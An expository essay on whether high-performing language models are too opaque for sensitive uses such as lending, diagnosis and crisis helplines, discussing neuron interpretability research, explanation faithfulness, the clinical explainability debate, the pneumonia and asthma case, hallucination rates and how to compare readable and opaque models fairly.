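# The trade-off between performance and transparency in large language models, and what it means for their use in sensitive settings

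## Why high-performing language models are hard to explain

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It is a neural network, a large collection of simple arithmetic units whose settings, called parameters, come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (Singh, Inala and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only for networks with tens to hundreds of billions of parameters, and some models of 2026 have trillions.

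High-performing language models can handle open questions in ordinary language, which makes them attractive for work that used to need a trained person. A bank might use one to decide whether to refuse a loan, a hospital to suggest a diagnosis to a doctor, or a helpline to answer someone who writes in distress. These settings are sensitive because an error can seriously harm a person's health, liberty, livelihood or rights. People in such settings tend to want reasons. A refused applicant wants to know what to contest, and a doctor wants to know what the suggested diagnosis is based on. The common worry is that nobody can explain the outputs of the best-performing models, so that better performance comes with less transparency, meaning that the people concerned are less able to find out how a system reaches its outputs.

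### A loan rule and a neural network

Suppose a bank decides on loans with five lines:

1. Refuse if the applicant missed a payment in the past year.
2. Refuse if debt payments take more than 40% of income.
3. Refuse if the applicant has held the current job for less than six months.
4. Refuse if the loan exceeds four times annual income.
5. Otherwise, approve.

The rule is a symbolic model, whose steps are explicit rules or statements that a person can read. For example, an applicant might have a clean payment record, three years in her job and a request to borrow twice her annual income, but be refused under line 2 because her debt payments take 45% of what she earns. She can see the reason and either dispute the 45% figure or pay down some debt and apply again. A critic can also challenge the rule itself, for instance because line 3 disadvantages seasonal workers.

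Now give the same four facts to a small neural network. Each unit in it multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero:

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + b)

With weights of 0.8, 1.9, −0.3 and 0.6 and a constant of 0.1, the applicant's figures (0 missed payments, 0.45, 3 years, 2 times income) give 0 + 0.855 − 0.9 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 1.255. This number has no particular meaning. A network with a hundred such units and a final unit that combines their outputs into one score has 601 parameters. Training sets them by going through thousands of past loans and adjusting each parameter in the direction that makes the score less wrong, so nobody chose the weight of 1.9. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her, the bank could print all 601 numbers with the complete arithmetic, but this accurate answer would tell her nothing she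 could use.

A large language model is a sub-symbolic model, one whose knowledge is spread across many learned numbers with no individual meaning. The concepts a network computes with need not line up with its individual units, an idea that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces to Paul Smolensky's work of 1986.

Some models, such as the linear formula y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + …, lie between the rule and the network. Each input has one coefficient, whose sign shows the direction of the input's influence and whose size shows the strength. But *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) points out that when two inputs rise and fall together, such as income and loan size, the coefficients no longer show what each one contributes. A short formula is easier to read than a long one, but it can still be hard to interpret.

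Most early AI was symbolic, and a program could explain its reasoning by printing a trace of its inference steps. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that these explanations still fell short of what users needed, and that the systems were too brittle for real-world complexity. Learned models took over because they performed better.

### From text to the next token

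A language model does the same kind of arithmetic as the small network, but on text and at a much larger scale. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has its own vector, a list of numbers (often several thousand) learned in training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* describes how each layer takes the current vector at each position, computes a contribution and adds it to that vector. Attention layers move information between positions, so a name early in a sentence can affect the computation at a later word. The other layers, called MLP layers, work on each position separately.

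At the end, the model turns the final vector at the last position into a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In a simplified example, the text is "After reviewing the file, the bank decided to" and the vocabulary has only three tokens: "refuse" with a score of 3, "approve" with 2 and "wait" with 0. The formula gives them probabilities of about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one.

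A language model uses its parameters, which are numbers fixed once training ends, to compute other numbers, called activations, for each text. Researchers usually use "neuron" as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) do in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, to mean a single unit inside an MLP layer that outputs one number, its activation. A neuron "fires" when its activation is large.

If a language model refuses a loan, the immediate cause is that "refuse" scored higher than "approve". The model calculates those scores through billions of multiplications, none of which is a rule that someone could point to as the reason for the refusal.

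### Why single neurons are hard to read

Language models would be much easier to explain if each neuron stood for one thing. An auditor could then check whether the "debt" or "postcode" neuron fired. Early attempts to read models this way went badly. The same neuron might fire on legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes two projects from 2023. In one, the median neuron of a small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In the other, about 1.7% of neurons were judged interpretable by the most generous measure.

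The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a combination of neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this is legal text". In an example from *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Neuron 1 on its own then means neither "cat" nor "chair". Since n neurons form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, 10,000 neurons form nearly 50 million. Real networks use weighted combinations of many neurons, which researchers picture as directions in a space with one dimension per neuron.

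This scheme can produce the pattern for a feature that isn't in the text. If a text mentions a cat and a chair at once, all three neurons fire, and the pattern for "bread" appears as well. Such collisions stay rare as long as only a few features are present at a time. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2023, therefore tied superposition to sparsity, explaining that it can arise in training when each useful feature appears in only a small part of the data.

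The superposition explanation is now disputed. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its early examples. In this account, a neuron's odd-looking uses mostly develop from one another. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (positive and negative activations, counted separately) had one main function. Cammarata calls this account a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on how weak an activation the auditor counts and what the auditor considers a single function.

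The follow-up by Tigges and colleagues offers stronger evidence because it uses ablation, which means removing part of an input or a model to see whether the output changes. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Some neurons still responded to a mix of concepts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it adds the token "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed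 two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Other recent work is less encouraging. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that bigger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. Within the Gemma 3 family, that number grows roughly twentyfold between the smallest model and the biggest. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) would look for superposition in the running vector between the layers, where the need for compression is greater. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) shows that adding a single vector to a model's activations can steer it towards four different tasks, depending only on the vector's strength, so a direction in that space may not stand for one concept.

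Even on the optimistic findings, being able to interpret individual neurons does not make a model's decisions easy to understand. In the ablation test, the Qwen model still needed 320 neurons per layer for every token. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons were generally related to the fact. Explaining one refused loan in these terms would therefore involve listing a very large number of neurons.

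### What counts as an explanation

A model is opaque when people cannot follow how it works. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from functions that are proprietary. Rudin's example of a proprietary function is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Its owner does not publish the formula. Even a simple model, such as the bank's five-line rule, would be just as opaque to the applicant if the bank kept it secret.

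Disclosure removes the opacity caused by secrecy, but not the opacity caused by a model's complexity. Anyone can download all the parameters of an open model such as Llama or Qwen, but that doesn't make them easier to understand. Many commercial language models are opaque in both ways. Singh and colleagues note that outsiders can often reach them only through a proprietary text interface, with no access to the parameters, and that the units are too numerous for a person to inspect anyway. Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, draws on the philosopher Florian Boge to distinguish opacity about how a model was made, which is often accidental and which developers could reduce by keeping better records of their data and settings, from opacity in how the network encodes what it has learned, which is inherent to the method.

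People can get reasons from a learned model in two broad ways. They can use a model that is interpretable by design, such as the five-line rule, in which the parts a person reads are the parts that produce the output. Or they can keep the opaque model and add a post hoc explanation, which uses a separate method after training to account for the model's output. Such a method might vary the applicant's figures, measure how the network's score changes, and report that debt payments mattered most.

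An added explanation can sound right but be wrong about the model. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the output, and plausible if readers find it convincing. Suppose a bank's network also receives postcodes and refused our applicant mainly because of hers, but the explanation cites her debt payments of 45%. The figure is correct and any banker would accept the reason, but the explanation is unfaithful. She could pay off her debts and be refused again. Explanations can also be faithful without being plausible. The printout of all 601 numbers was faithful, but it convinced nobody.

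Rudin gives an example from criminal justice in which a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the American data, so a second model could mimic the predictions quite well with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", even though the original model never used race. An explanation can therefore closely match a model's outputs without reflecting how the model computes them. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is also wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader cannot tell which cases are wrong.

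### Breiman's dilemma and DARPA's chart

The belief that more accurate models are harder to understand is older than language models. The statistician Leo Breiman gave the classic statement of it in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). Statisticians in the data-modelling culture, which Breiman estimated to be 98% of the profession, assume a simple formula for how nature produces the data and then estimate its coefficients. Those in the algorithmic culture treat nature's mechanism as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on new cases.

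Breiman helped invent a popular method for growing decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and he gave trees an A+ for interpretability. He once showed a group of Colorado judges a large tree about trial delays, in which one branch split off District N, where cases took longer. On the way out, he overheard a judge say that he had known those people were dragging their feet. Breiman gave trees only a B for prediction. He gave an A+ to his own random forests, which grow perhaps a hundred trees with some randomness in each and let them vote, but he gave them an F for interpretability because nobody can follow a hundred trees at once. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after the old preference for simple explanations, and wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods."

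Even in "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures", the founding paper on this trade-off, the accuracy lost by using a readable model ranged from large to almost none, depending on the data. Replacing a single decision tree with a random forest, which is harder to interpret, cut the error on new cases from 5.9% to 2.9% for breast cancer data and from 12.4% to 3.4% for letter recognition. For diabetes data, the error fell only from 25.3% to 24.2%.

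Breiman did not think this was a reason to reject complex models. Friends in biostatistics told him that doctors can interpret logistic regression (a formula with one coefficient per input) and would choose it over a more accurate black box. He replied that "the goal is not interpretability, but accurate information". He supported this with data on 155 hepatitis patients, in which logistic regression got 17.4% of outcomes wrong and a random forest got 12.3% wrong. To find out which inputs the forest relied on, he scrambled them one at a time and measured how much the error rate rose. Two inputs stood out that the regression coefficients had not identified as important. The difference in accuracy is only about eight patients, which is weak evidence for a general conclusion. His scrambling procedure, however, is an early example of post hoc explanation, and many later methods resemble it.

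Breiman also warned against trusting a model just because it is readable. When he removed a random 2–3% of the data and grew a decision tree again, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same error, which left it unclear which tree gave the right reasons. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event.

In August 2016, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, briefed possible applicants to a planned programme on explainable AI. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), presented at the briefing, showed the trade-off as a chart with prediction accuracy on one axis and explainability on the other. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, was at the accurate and unexplainable end, decision trees were at the opposite end,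 and other techniques were in between. DARPA wanted to recruit teams to improve the trade-off by building models that are interpretable by design, training deep networks to learn more explainable features, or inferring an explainable model from a black box.

The chart fairly represents what many researchers believed, but it is not evidence that they were right. Gunning labelled the explainability axis "notional", neither axis has units, and, as Rudin objected, no data generated the figure. Gunning and Aha reprinted it in 2019, again as a notional graph, and wrote cautiously that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between performance and explainability. Turek, also for DARPA, was still showing it in 2021. Mumuni and Mumuni drew a similar figure in 2025, but noted that simple models are competitive on simpler problems. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*,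 denies that the trade-off holds in general.

### The argument in steps

Applied to language models, the belief becomes an argument against using them where errors do serious harm:

1. The best performance on demanding tasks requires a model with a great many parameters that carry its knowledge jointly.
2. People cannot read those parameters as reasons for an output.
3. Sensitive uses require reasons that someone can check.
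4. Therefore the best-performing models are unfit for sensitive uses.

Some people who build language models acknowledge that their opacity makes them harder to deploy. Singh and colleagues, at Microsoft, write that the inability to interpret language models has limited their use in medicine. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that opacity keeps AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical applications, and that it is a legal obstacle in mortgage assessment, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions.

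Head-to-head tests can examine whether performance really needs so many parameters acting jointly. Researchers fit a readable model and an opaque one to the same cases, then score both on new cases. Breiman's error rates come from a test of this kind, using the tree models available in 2001. The readable model must be one that somebody has tried hard to make accurate, or the gap will partly reflect a difference in effort. Results also depend on the type of input. A loan file is mostly figures and a message from a person in distress is free text, so a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

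Prediction and ablation are the useful tests of the claim that people cannot read a model's parameters. If a person with a description of the model's parts can predict its output on a new case, and if removing the part the description identifies as important changes the output as the description implies, then the parameters are readable to that extent. Labels for neurons, even accurate ones, do not yet meet this standard because they do not combine into an explanation of a whole decision that is short enough for someone to use.

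The need for checkable reasons is partly a legal question, which statutes and regulators' guidance can answer, and partly an ethical one. Herrera argues that an explanation protects a refused applicant's dignity and her right to challenge the outcome, which would hold even if the refusal were correct. People also want reasons because they expect them to prevent mistakes. A study could test this by giving one group of doctors a model's suggestions alone and another group the same suggestions with reasons, then counting how many wrong suggestions each group accepts. A long record of correct outputs might also serve some of the purposes that people expect reasons to serve.

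Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the model itself makes the decision and checkable reasons can come only from its parameters. These assumptions usually go unstated. A bank could have a language model extract the figures from an applicant's letters and leave the refusal to the five-line rule. A post hoc explanation might also prove faithful enough to check, as might the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer. Either can be tested by changing the supposed reason, running the model again, and seeing whether the answer changes.

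## Deciding what must be explained, to whom, and when tested reliability is enough

A refused applicant, a doctor and a person in distress need different things, so the demand for checkable reasons should not be applied to all sensitive uses alike. A bank, hospital or helpline should write down what its decision requires before it compares models. Four questions cover most of this: who acts on the output, who bears the consequences of an error, whether anyone can check the output without knowing how the model produced it, and whether there is time to check.

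| | Refusing a loan | Suggesting a diagnosis | Answering a person in distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts on the output? | The bank | The doctor | The person who wrote in |
| Who bears an error? | The applicant, or the bank if it lends to someone who defaults | The patient | The person who wrote in |
| Can anyone check it without knowing how the model produced it? | The figures, yes; the forecast, no | Often, with a further test | Only small parts of it |
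| Is there time to check? | Days | Minutes to weeks | Seconds |

The applicant can check the bank's figures against her payslips and statements, but nobody can check the forecast behind the refusal, because she never gets the loan. The bank sees which approved borrowers default but not which rejected applicants would have repaid, so its accuracy figures leave out mistaken refusals. A refusal can wait a few days, which leaves time to give her a reason and review the decision.

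When a model suggests diagnoses, it is easier for a doctor to catch a condition it wrongly includes than one it wrongly leaves out. If it suggests a blood clot in the lung, a scan can confirm or rule out the clot, whatever led the model to suggest it. If it suggests a chest infection and leaves the clot off its list, nothing on the list prompts the doctor to order the scan. The time available to check a diagnosis ranges from minutes for a patient who has collapsed to weeks for a slow-growing patch of skin.

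In the helpline conversation, no professional checks the reply before the person acts on it, and distress makes it harder for that person to judge advice. The helpline may never learn what happened afterwards. An explanation attached to the reply would not help the person at that moment. The people who most need to understand the system are the managers who decide whether to switch it on and the reviewers who later read the transcripts.

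### Who needs to know what

*AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) distinguishes a functional understanding of what a model can do from a mechanistic understanding of how it works. The helpline's managers mainly need functional understanding, such as how often the system misses a sign of danger. An engineer looking for the cause of those failures needs mechanistic understanding as well.

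*Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail which explanations suit which readers. Developers want to see how much each token contributed to an output and what happened inside the network. Auditors want logs and justifications they can reproduce. A doctor wants a clear rationale with some indication of uncertainty, and a patient wants plain language. One explanation will rarely serve all four. For example, the printout of the bank's 601 parameters is useless to the applicant but might help a developer find a bug.

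The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* recommends that anyone who evaluates an explanation should first name the user, the task and the decision it is meant to support. For the three examples, the written requirement could be quite short:

- **Loan:** the applicant can find out which facts in her file led to the refusal, and whether correcting or changing them would alter the result.
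- **Diagnosis:** the doctor can find the entries in the patient's record that support the suggestion, and knows how often such suggestions are wrong for similar patients.
- **Distress:** before launch, the helpline knows how often the system misses signs of danger or makes matters worse, and a trained person can take over any conversation.

The law may add further duties, especially for lenders. The helpline requires evidence about the system's behaviour, but no explanation of individual replies. Some philosophers and doctors would apply the same standard to the other two cases.

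### The case for relying on tested accuracy

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found neither a consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable nor a trend over time. They identify the philosopher Alex John London as the figurehead of the side that puts accuracy first. In 2019, London argued that critics hold AI to a standard that medicine itself does not meet. Doctors often do not know how a disease develops or why a treatment works, and many of their decisions rest on associations they could not fully explain. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure how it works. Other authors in the review cite acetaminophen, metformin and gastric bypass surgery as further examples.

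London also thinks that careful trials are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain their results. The history of breast cancer surgery shows why someone might believe this. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they reasoned that removing as much tissue as possible would leave less cancer to return. This reasoning was easy to follow but wrong. Trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well, but by then many women had undergone the larger one. If a hospital now chooses a model whose reasoning it can follow over a more accurate one, some patients will get a wrong diagnosis that the other model would have avoided.

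In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it for another purpose, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. They can often pursue those purposes directly. For example, a bank worried about discrimination can compare how often its network wrongly refuses creditworthy people in different groups, without examining the network's weights.

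Krishnan also distinguishes the cause of an output from its justification. In a comparison that Pedeferri (2021) quotes in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a person asked to justify an answer describes how their neurons are firing. A complete causal account of the loan network would likewise explain how it produced an output without justifying that output. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

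In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion from the failures of existing methods. They describe how explanations can mislead doctors about individual patients, and warn against requiring explainability for clinical use. They call instead for rigorous internal and external validation, which means testing a model on new cases from the place that supplied its training data and then on cases from elsewhere. Their advice applies "in the absence of suitable explainability methods", so a method that worked would weaken it but would not affect London's comparison with medicine.

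### Where an accuracy figure falls short

A model's accuracy in one setting may not hold in another. One paper in Blackman and Veerapen's review describes a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development but could not grade many of the images taken in poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand. The same paper argues that drug trial results transfer better to new settings, since a model can perform badly even in another hospital in the same city.

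This is a good reason to test a model where people will use it, but a weak reason to demand explanations. Explaining how the model graded each image would not have improved the lighting, whereas a week's trial in the clinic would have exposed the problem. Blackman and Veerapen similarly reply that users can spot poor generalisation from open records of a model's development and training data, and that a wrong answer can come with a rational-looking explanation.

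Language models are harder to test. A model that grades eye images has one kind of input and a few possible outputs, so a hospital can restrict it to the task on which it passed testing, whereas a language model accepts any text. Liao and Vaughan point out that a language model's answers can change when the provider updates it or a developer rewords its instructions, and that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A test result therefore covers one version of the model with one set of instructions, and the hospital has to repeat the test when either changes.

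An accuracy figure is also an average over many patients, so it may not hold for the one a doctor is treating. Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis for 950 of 1,000 test patients. If 100 of them have a rare condition and the model is wrong about 30 of those, its accuracy is 70% for that group and almost 98% for everyone else. Testing each group separately would reveal this gap, but only for the groups that testers thought to check.

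Another author in the review argues that lithium is a poor comparison. A doctor may not know how lithium works, but knows why they are prescribing it to this patient and would reconsider if the patient differed greatly from the people in the trials. With an opaque model, the doctor doesn't know which facts affected the output. Blackman and Veerapen reply that the doctor can likewise compare the patient with the people in the model's training data. That works for age or ethnicity if the developer publishes those details, but not when the relevant fact is missing from the patient's record.

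One of the better arguments for giving reasons is that they help people notice when a model is missing a fact. The applicant may have paid off a car loan last week while the bank's file still includes the payments. If the bank tells her that debt payments led to the refusal, she can see the mistake, but if it tells her only that its model is right 95% of the time, she has no reason to mention the loan. A doctor who knows that a patient has just started a new drug is in the same position. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who distrusts a prediction because the explanation treats some laboratory results as harmless when the doctor finds them worrying.

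Whether a reader can use an explanation in this way depends on the data. Ghassemi and colleagues doubt that people can judge explanations of single cases, but Cinà and colleagues think this is mostly a problem with images. When a method highlights the area around a kidney, nobody can tell whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place, but a patient's glucose level means something on its own. Free text probably falls between the two, since the word "asthma" is meaningful on its own but putting "no history of" before it reverses the meaning.

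Herrera's point that a refused applicant deserves a reason even when the refusal is correct applies in medicine too. *"Just" accuracy?*, a reply to London, argues that procedural fairness demands explanations when AI helps to allocate medical resources. If two patients need the last intensive care bed, the one who doesn't get it has a claim to know the reasons and to dispute them. Better accuracy would make a wrong decision less likely, but it would not give the patient a way to contest one.

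Cinà and colleagues argue that a hospital can demand both testing and explanation instead of choosing between them. They also question the comparison with drugs. Hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines, because users must understand something about the machine to control how it can fail. *Putting explainable AI in context* adds that AI, unlike most medical technology, offers a diagnosis as a colleague would, and that it may rely on possibly spurious correlations that no doctor would think to look for.

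These replies do not show that every model needs an explanation. Cinà and colleagues themselves suggest that a tool that speeds up image reconstruction might not need one, while a tool that predicts complications might, if doctors must evaluate the reasons for the risk. Blackman and Veerapen find the case against opaque models compelling when a model acts on its own, and complain that many authors assume models always do. Tested reliability is most convincing when the task is narrow, the model is used in the setting where it was tested, errors are discovered quickly, and nobody is entitled to a reason. The loan example does not meet the last two requirements. The diagnostic suggestion may meet all four, at least for medical conditions that a further test can confirm.

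### The pneumonia model and the asthma rule

The best-known case in this debate is a pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Nobody looked inside the neural network involved, though people often say that doctors caught it making a dangerous mistake. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives a first-hand account.

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.) The team also tried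 a program that learns readable rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but the team noticed that one of its rules gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

The rule was true of the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that lowered their death rate.

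Ordinary accuracy testing would not have revealed the danger. Suppose 11% of all pneumonia patients die, while those with asthma die 5% of the time with intensive care but would die 25% of the time at home. (The asthma figures are invented.) A model trained on the records predicts a 5% risk of death for asthmatic patients. New records from the same hospitals match this prediction because those hospitals still send such patients to intensive care. The 25% death rate would appear only after hospitals used the prediction to send asthmatic patients home.

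The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew of several fixes, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks anyway, because they could not tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received prompt treatment, and a network might have learned to send them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one coefficient.

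Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the records of 14,199 patients from the project. The model adds up a separate risk curve for each input, plus a few terms for pairs of inputs. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original team had not noticed. Caruana explains in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the old rule learner had produced no rule about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody suspected a problem there. In an interview with Sylvia (2024), Caruana said such effects had been in all the models without anyone knowing.

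The case supports readable models because they can expose faults that nobody thought to test for. Anyone who already suspected a problem with asthma could have switched that input on and off in the opaque network and watched the predicted risk change. Without that suspicion, they would have had to try 46 inputs and 1,035 pairs of inputs, then decide which results looked medically odd. The 1990s rule learner shows the limits of readability, since it revealed one fault but missed others.

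Defenders of tested accuracy can reply that the models were tested on the wrong question. They correctly predicted who would die under existing care, but the hospitals wanted to know who could safely stay at home. A clinical trial would have tested that directly, but some asthmatic patients might have died in it. Cinà and colleagues therefore see explanation as a way for developers to discard an implausible model before a trial begins. Because this benefit comes from developers inspecting the whole model, the case gives much less support to the idea that every patient or doctor needs an explanation of every prediction.

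### Checking the output instead of the model

For some tasks, a person can ignore how a model works because the output can be checked on its own. One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's language model, Claude, and released it on November 20. Nobody can say how Claude's parameters produced the proof, and it is far too long for a person to read.

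Neither fact casts doubt on the result. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step against fixed rules of logic. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks. People still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof relies on no extra assumptions, but they can do that without understanding anything about Claude.

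This works because mathematicians can state exactly what counts as a correct proof, and because the checking program does not depend on the model. A loan decision partly meets these conditions. A short program can recalculate the applicant's debt ratio and confirm that the refusal follows from the bank's rule, but it cannot check whether the rule is fair or whether she would have repaid. For the diagnosis, a scan or blood test can serve as the check. If the model cites an entry in the patient's record, the doctor can also look it up, but this confirms only the cited fact, not the conclusion drawn from it.

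No program can certify a model's reply to a person in distress, and two experienced counsellors might disagree about it. Suppose someone writes that they feel like a burden to their family, and the model encourages them to call their sister. This may be good advice, or the sister may be the person they are afraid of. Reviewers can check some parts of the reply, such as whether it gives the correct emergency number and asks about immediate danger, but a reply could pass these checks and still leave the person feeling worse.

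A helpline could also question the system much as people question one another, as Nick Chater and Simon Myers recommend in an article for Warwick Business School. They suggest changing an assumption to see whether the answer changes, looking for contradictions across related answers, and continuing for a whole conversation instead of a single query. This could reveal, for instance, that the system treats a threat as serious in one wording but misses it in another. But they warn that a system may pass every such check and still be unreliable in ways that matter.

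### Guessing and average accuracy

When nobody can check an answer in time, it matters a great deal whether a model declines to answer questions it would get wrong. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The test's accuracy score is the share of correct answers among all questions, including those the model declines to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

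Leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they cannot answer correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of such questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The models ran at different effort settings, so small differences would mean little, but the differences here are large.

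Take two models that each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. (The 600 is only for illustration.) With a guessing rate of 59%, the first model gives 236 wrong answers and declines 164 questions. With a rate of 4%, the other gives 16 wrong answers and declines 384. Both have an accuracy of 60%. Yet 28% of the answers that the first model gives are wrong, compared with under 3% for the other. If a is the accuracy and g the guessing rate, the share of given answers that are wrong is

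(1 − a)g / (a + (1 − a)g)

A model can be highly accurate and still guess. GPT-6.2 Astra, with its rate of 59%, had the second-highest accuracy of any model on the test. A doctor who knew only its accuracy could not tell which of its confident answers were guesses. Developers can evidently reduce the problem, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's improvement to fewer hallucinations. Declining to answer has its own risk, however. A doctor can turn to a textbook or a colleague, but a person in distress who receives no answer may stop writing.

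The test consists of factual questions, so its figures do not predict how often a model will misjudge a patient or a conversation. But they show that a hospital should count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, using its own cases. It can do this without examining the model's internal workings, which supports London's position.

Testing for rare but severe errors requires many cases. If a helpline reviews n test conversations and finds no serious errors, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Finding none in 300 conversations therefore only rules out rates above about 1%, so a service that handles 10,000 conversations a month could still make 100 serious errors in that time. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the helpline would need about 30,000 test conversations without a serious error, all similar to real ones, and reviewers who could recognise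 such errors.

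## Testing whether a transparent model does as well

A bank that thinks it must choose between accuracy and readable reasons can test this on its past loans. It sets some aside, trains the best readable model and the best opaque model it can on the rest, and counts the mistakes each makes on the loans it set aside. The result holds only for that bank's applicants and the question the models were trained to answer, but the bank only needs to know how much accuracy, if any, it would lose on its own loans by using the readable model.

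### Setting up a fair comparison

Suppose the bank has 10,000 past loans and knows which borrowers repaid. It might set aside 1,000 as a test set and train on the other 9,000. Nearly every method has settings that an analyst must choose, such as the maximum number of questions in a decision tree. Analysts usually choose them by cross-validation. They split the 9,000 loans into, say, five parts, train on four, check on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used as the check. They must not use the test loans to choose settings. Otherwise, a model could win partly because its settings happened to suit those loans.

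A fair test also requires putting the same effort into both models. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, write that tuning a method's settings often improves results more easily than switching to another method. Rudin thinks unfair comparisons are common in published research. Reviewers often reject papers that report small gains, which encourages authors to leave out strong competing methods or tune them badly.

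The readable side should include at least a rule list, a scoring system and an additive model. A rule list is a series of if-then statements, like the bank's five-line loan rule, except that an algorithm finds the statements in the data. One way is to search for the list with the smallest value of

share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ set at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it removes at least one percentage point of error.

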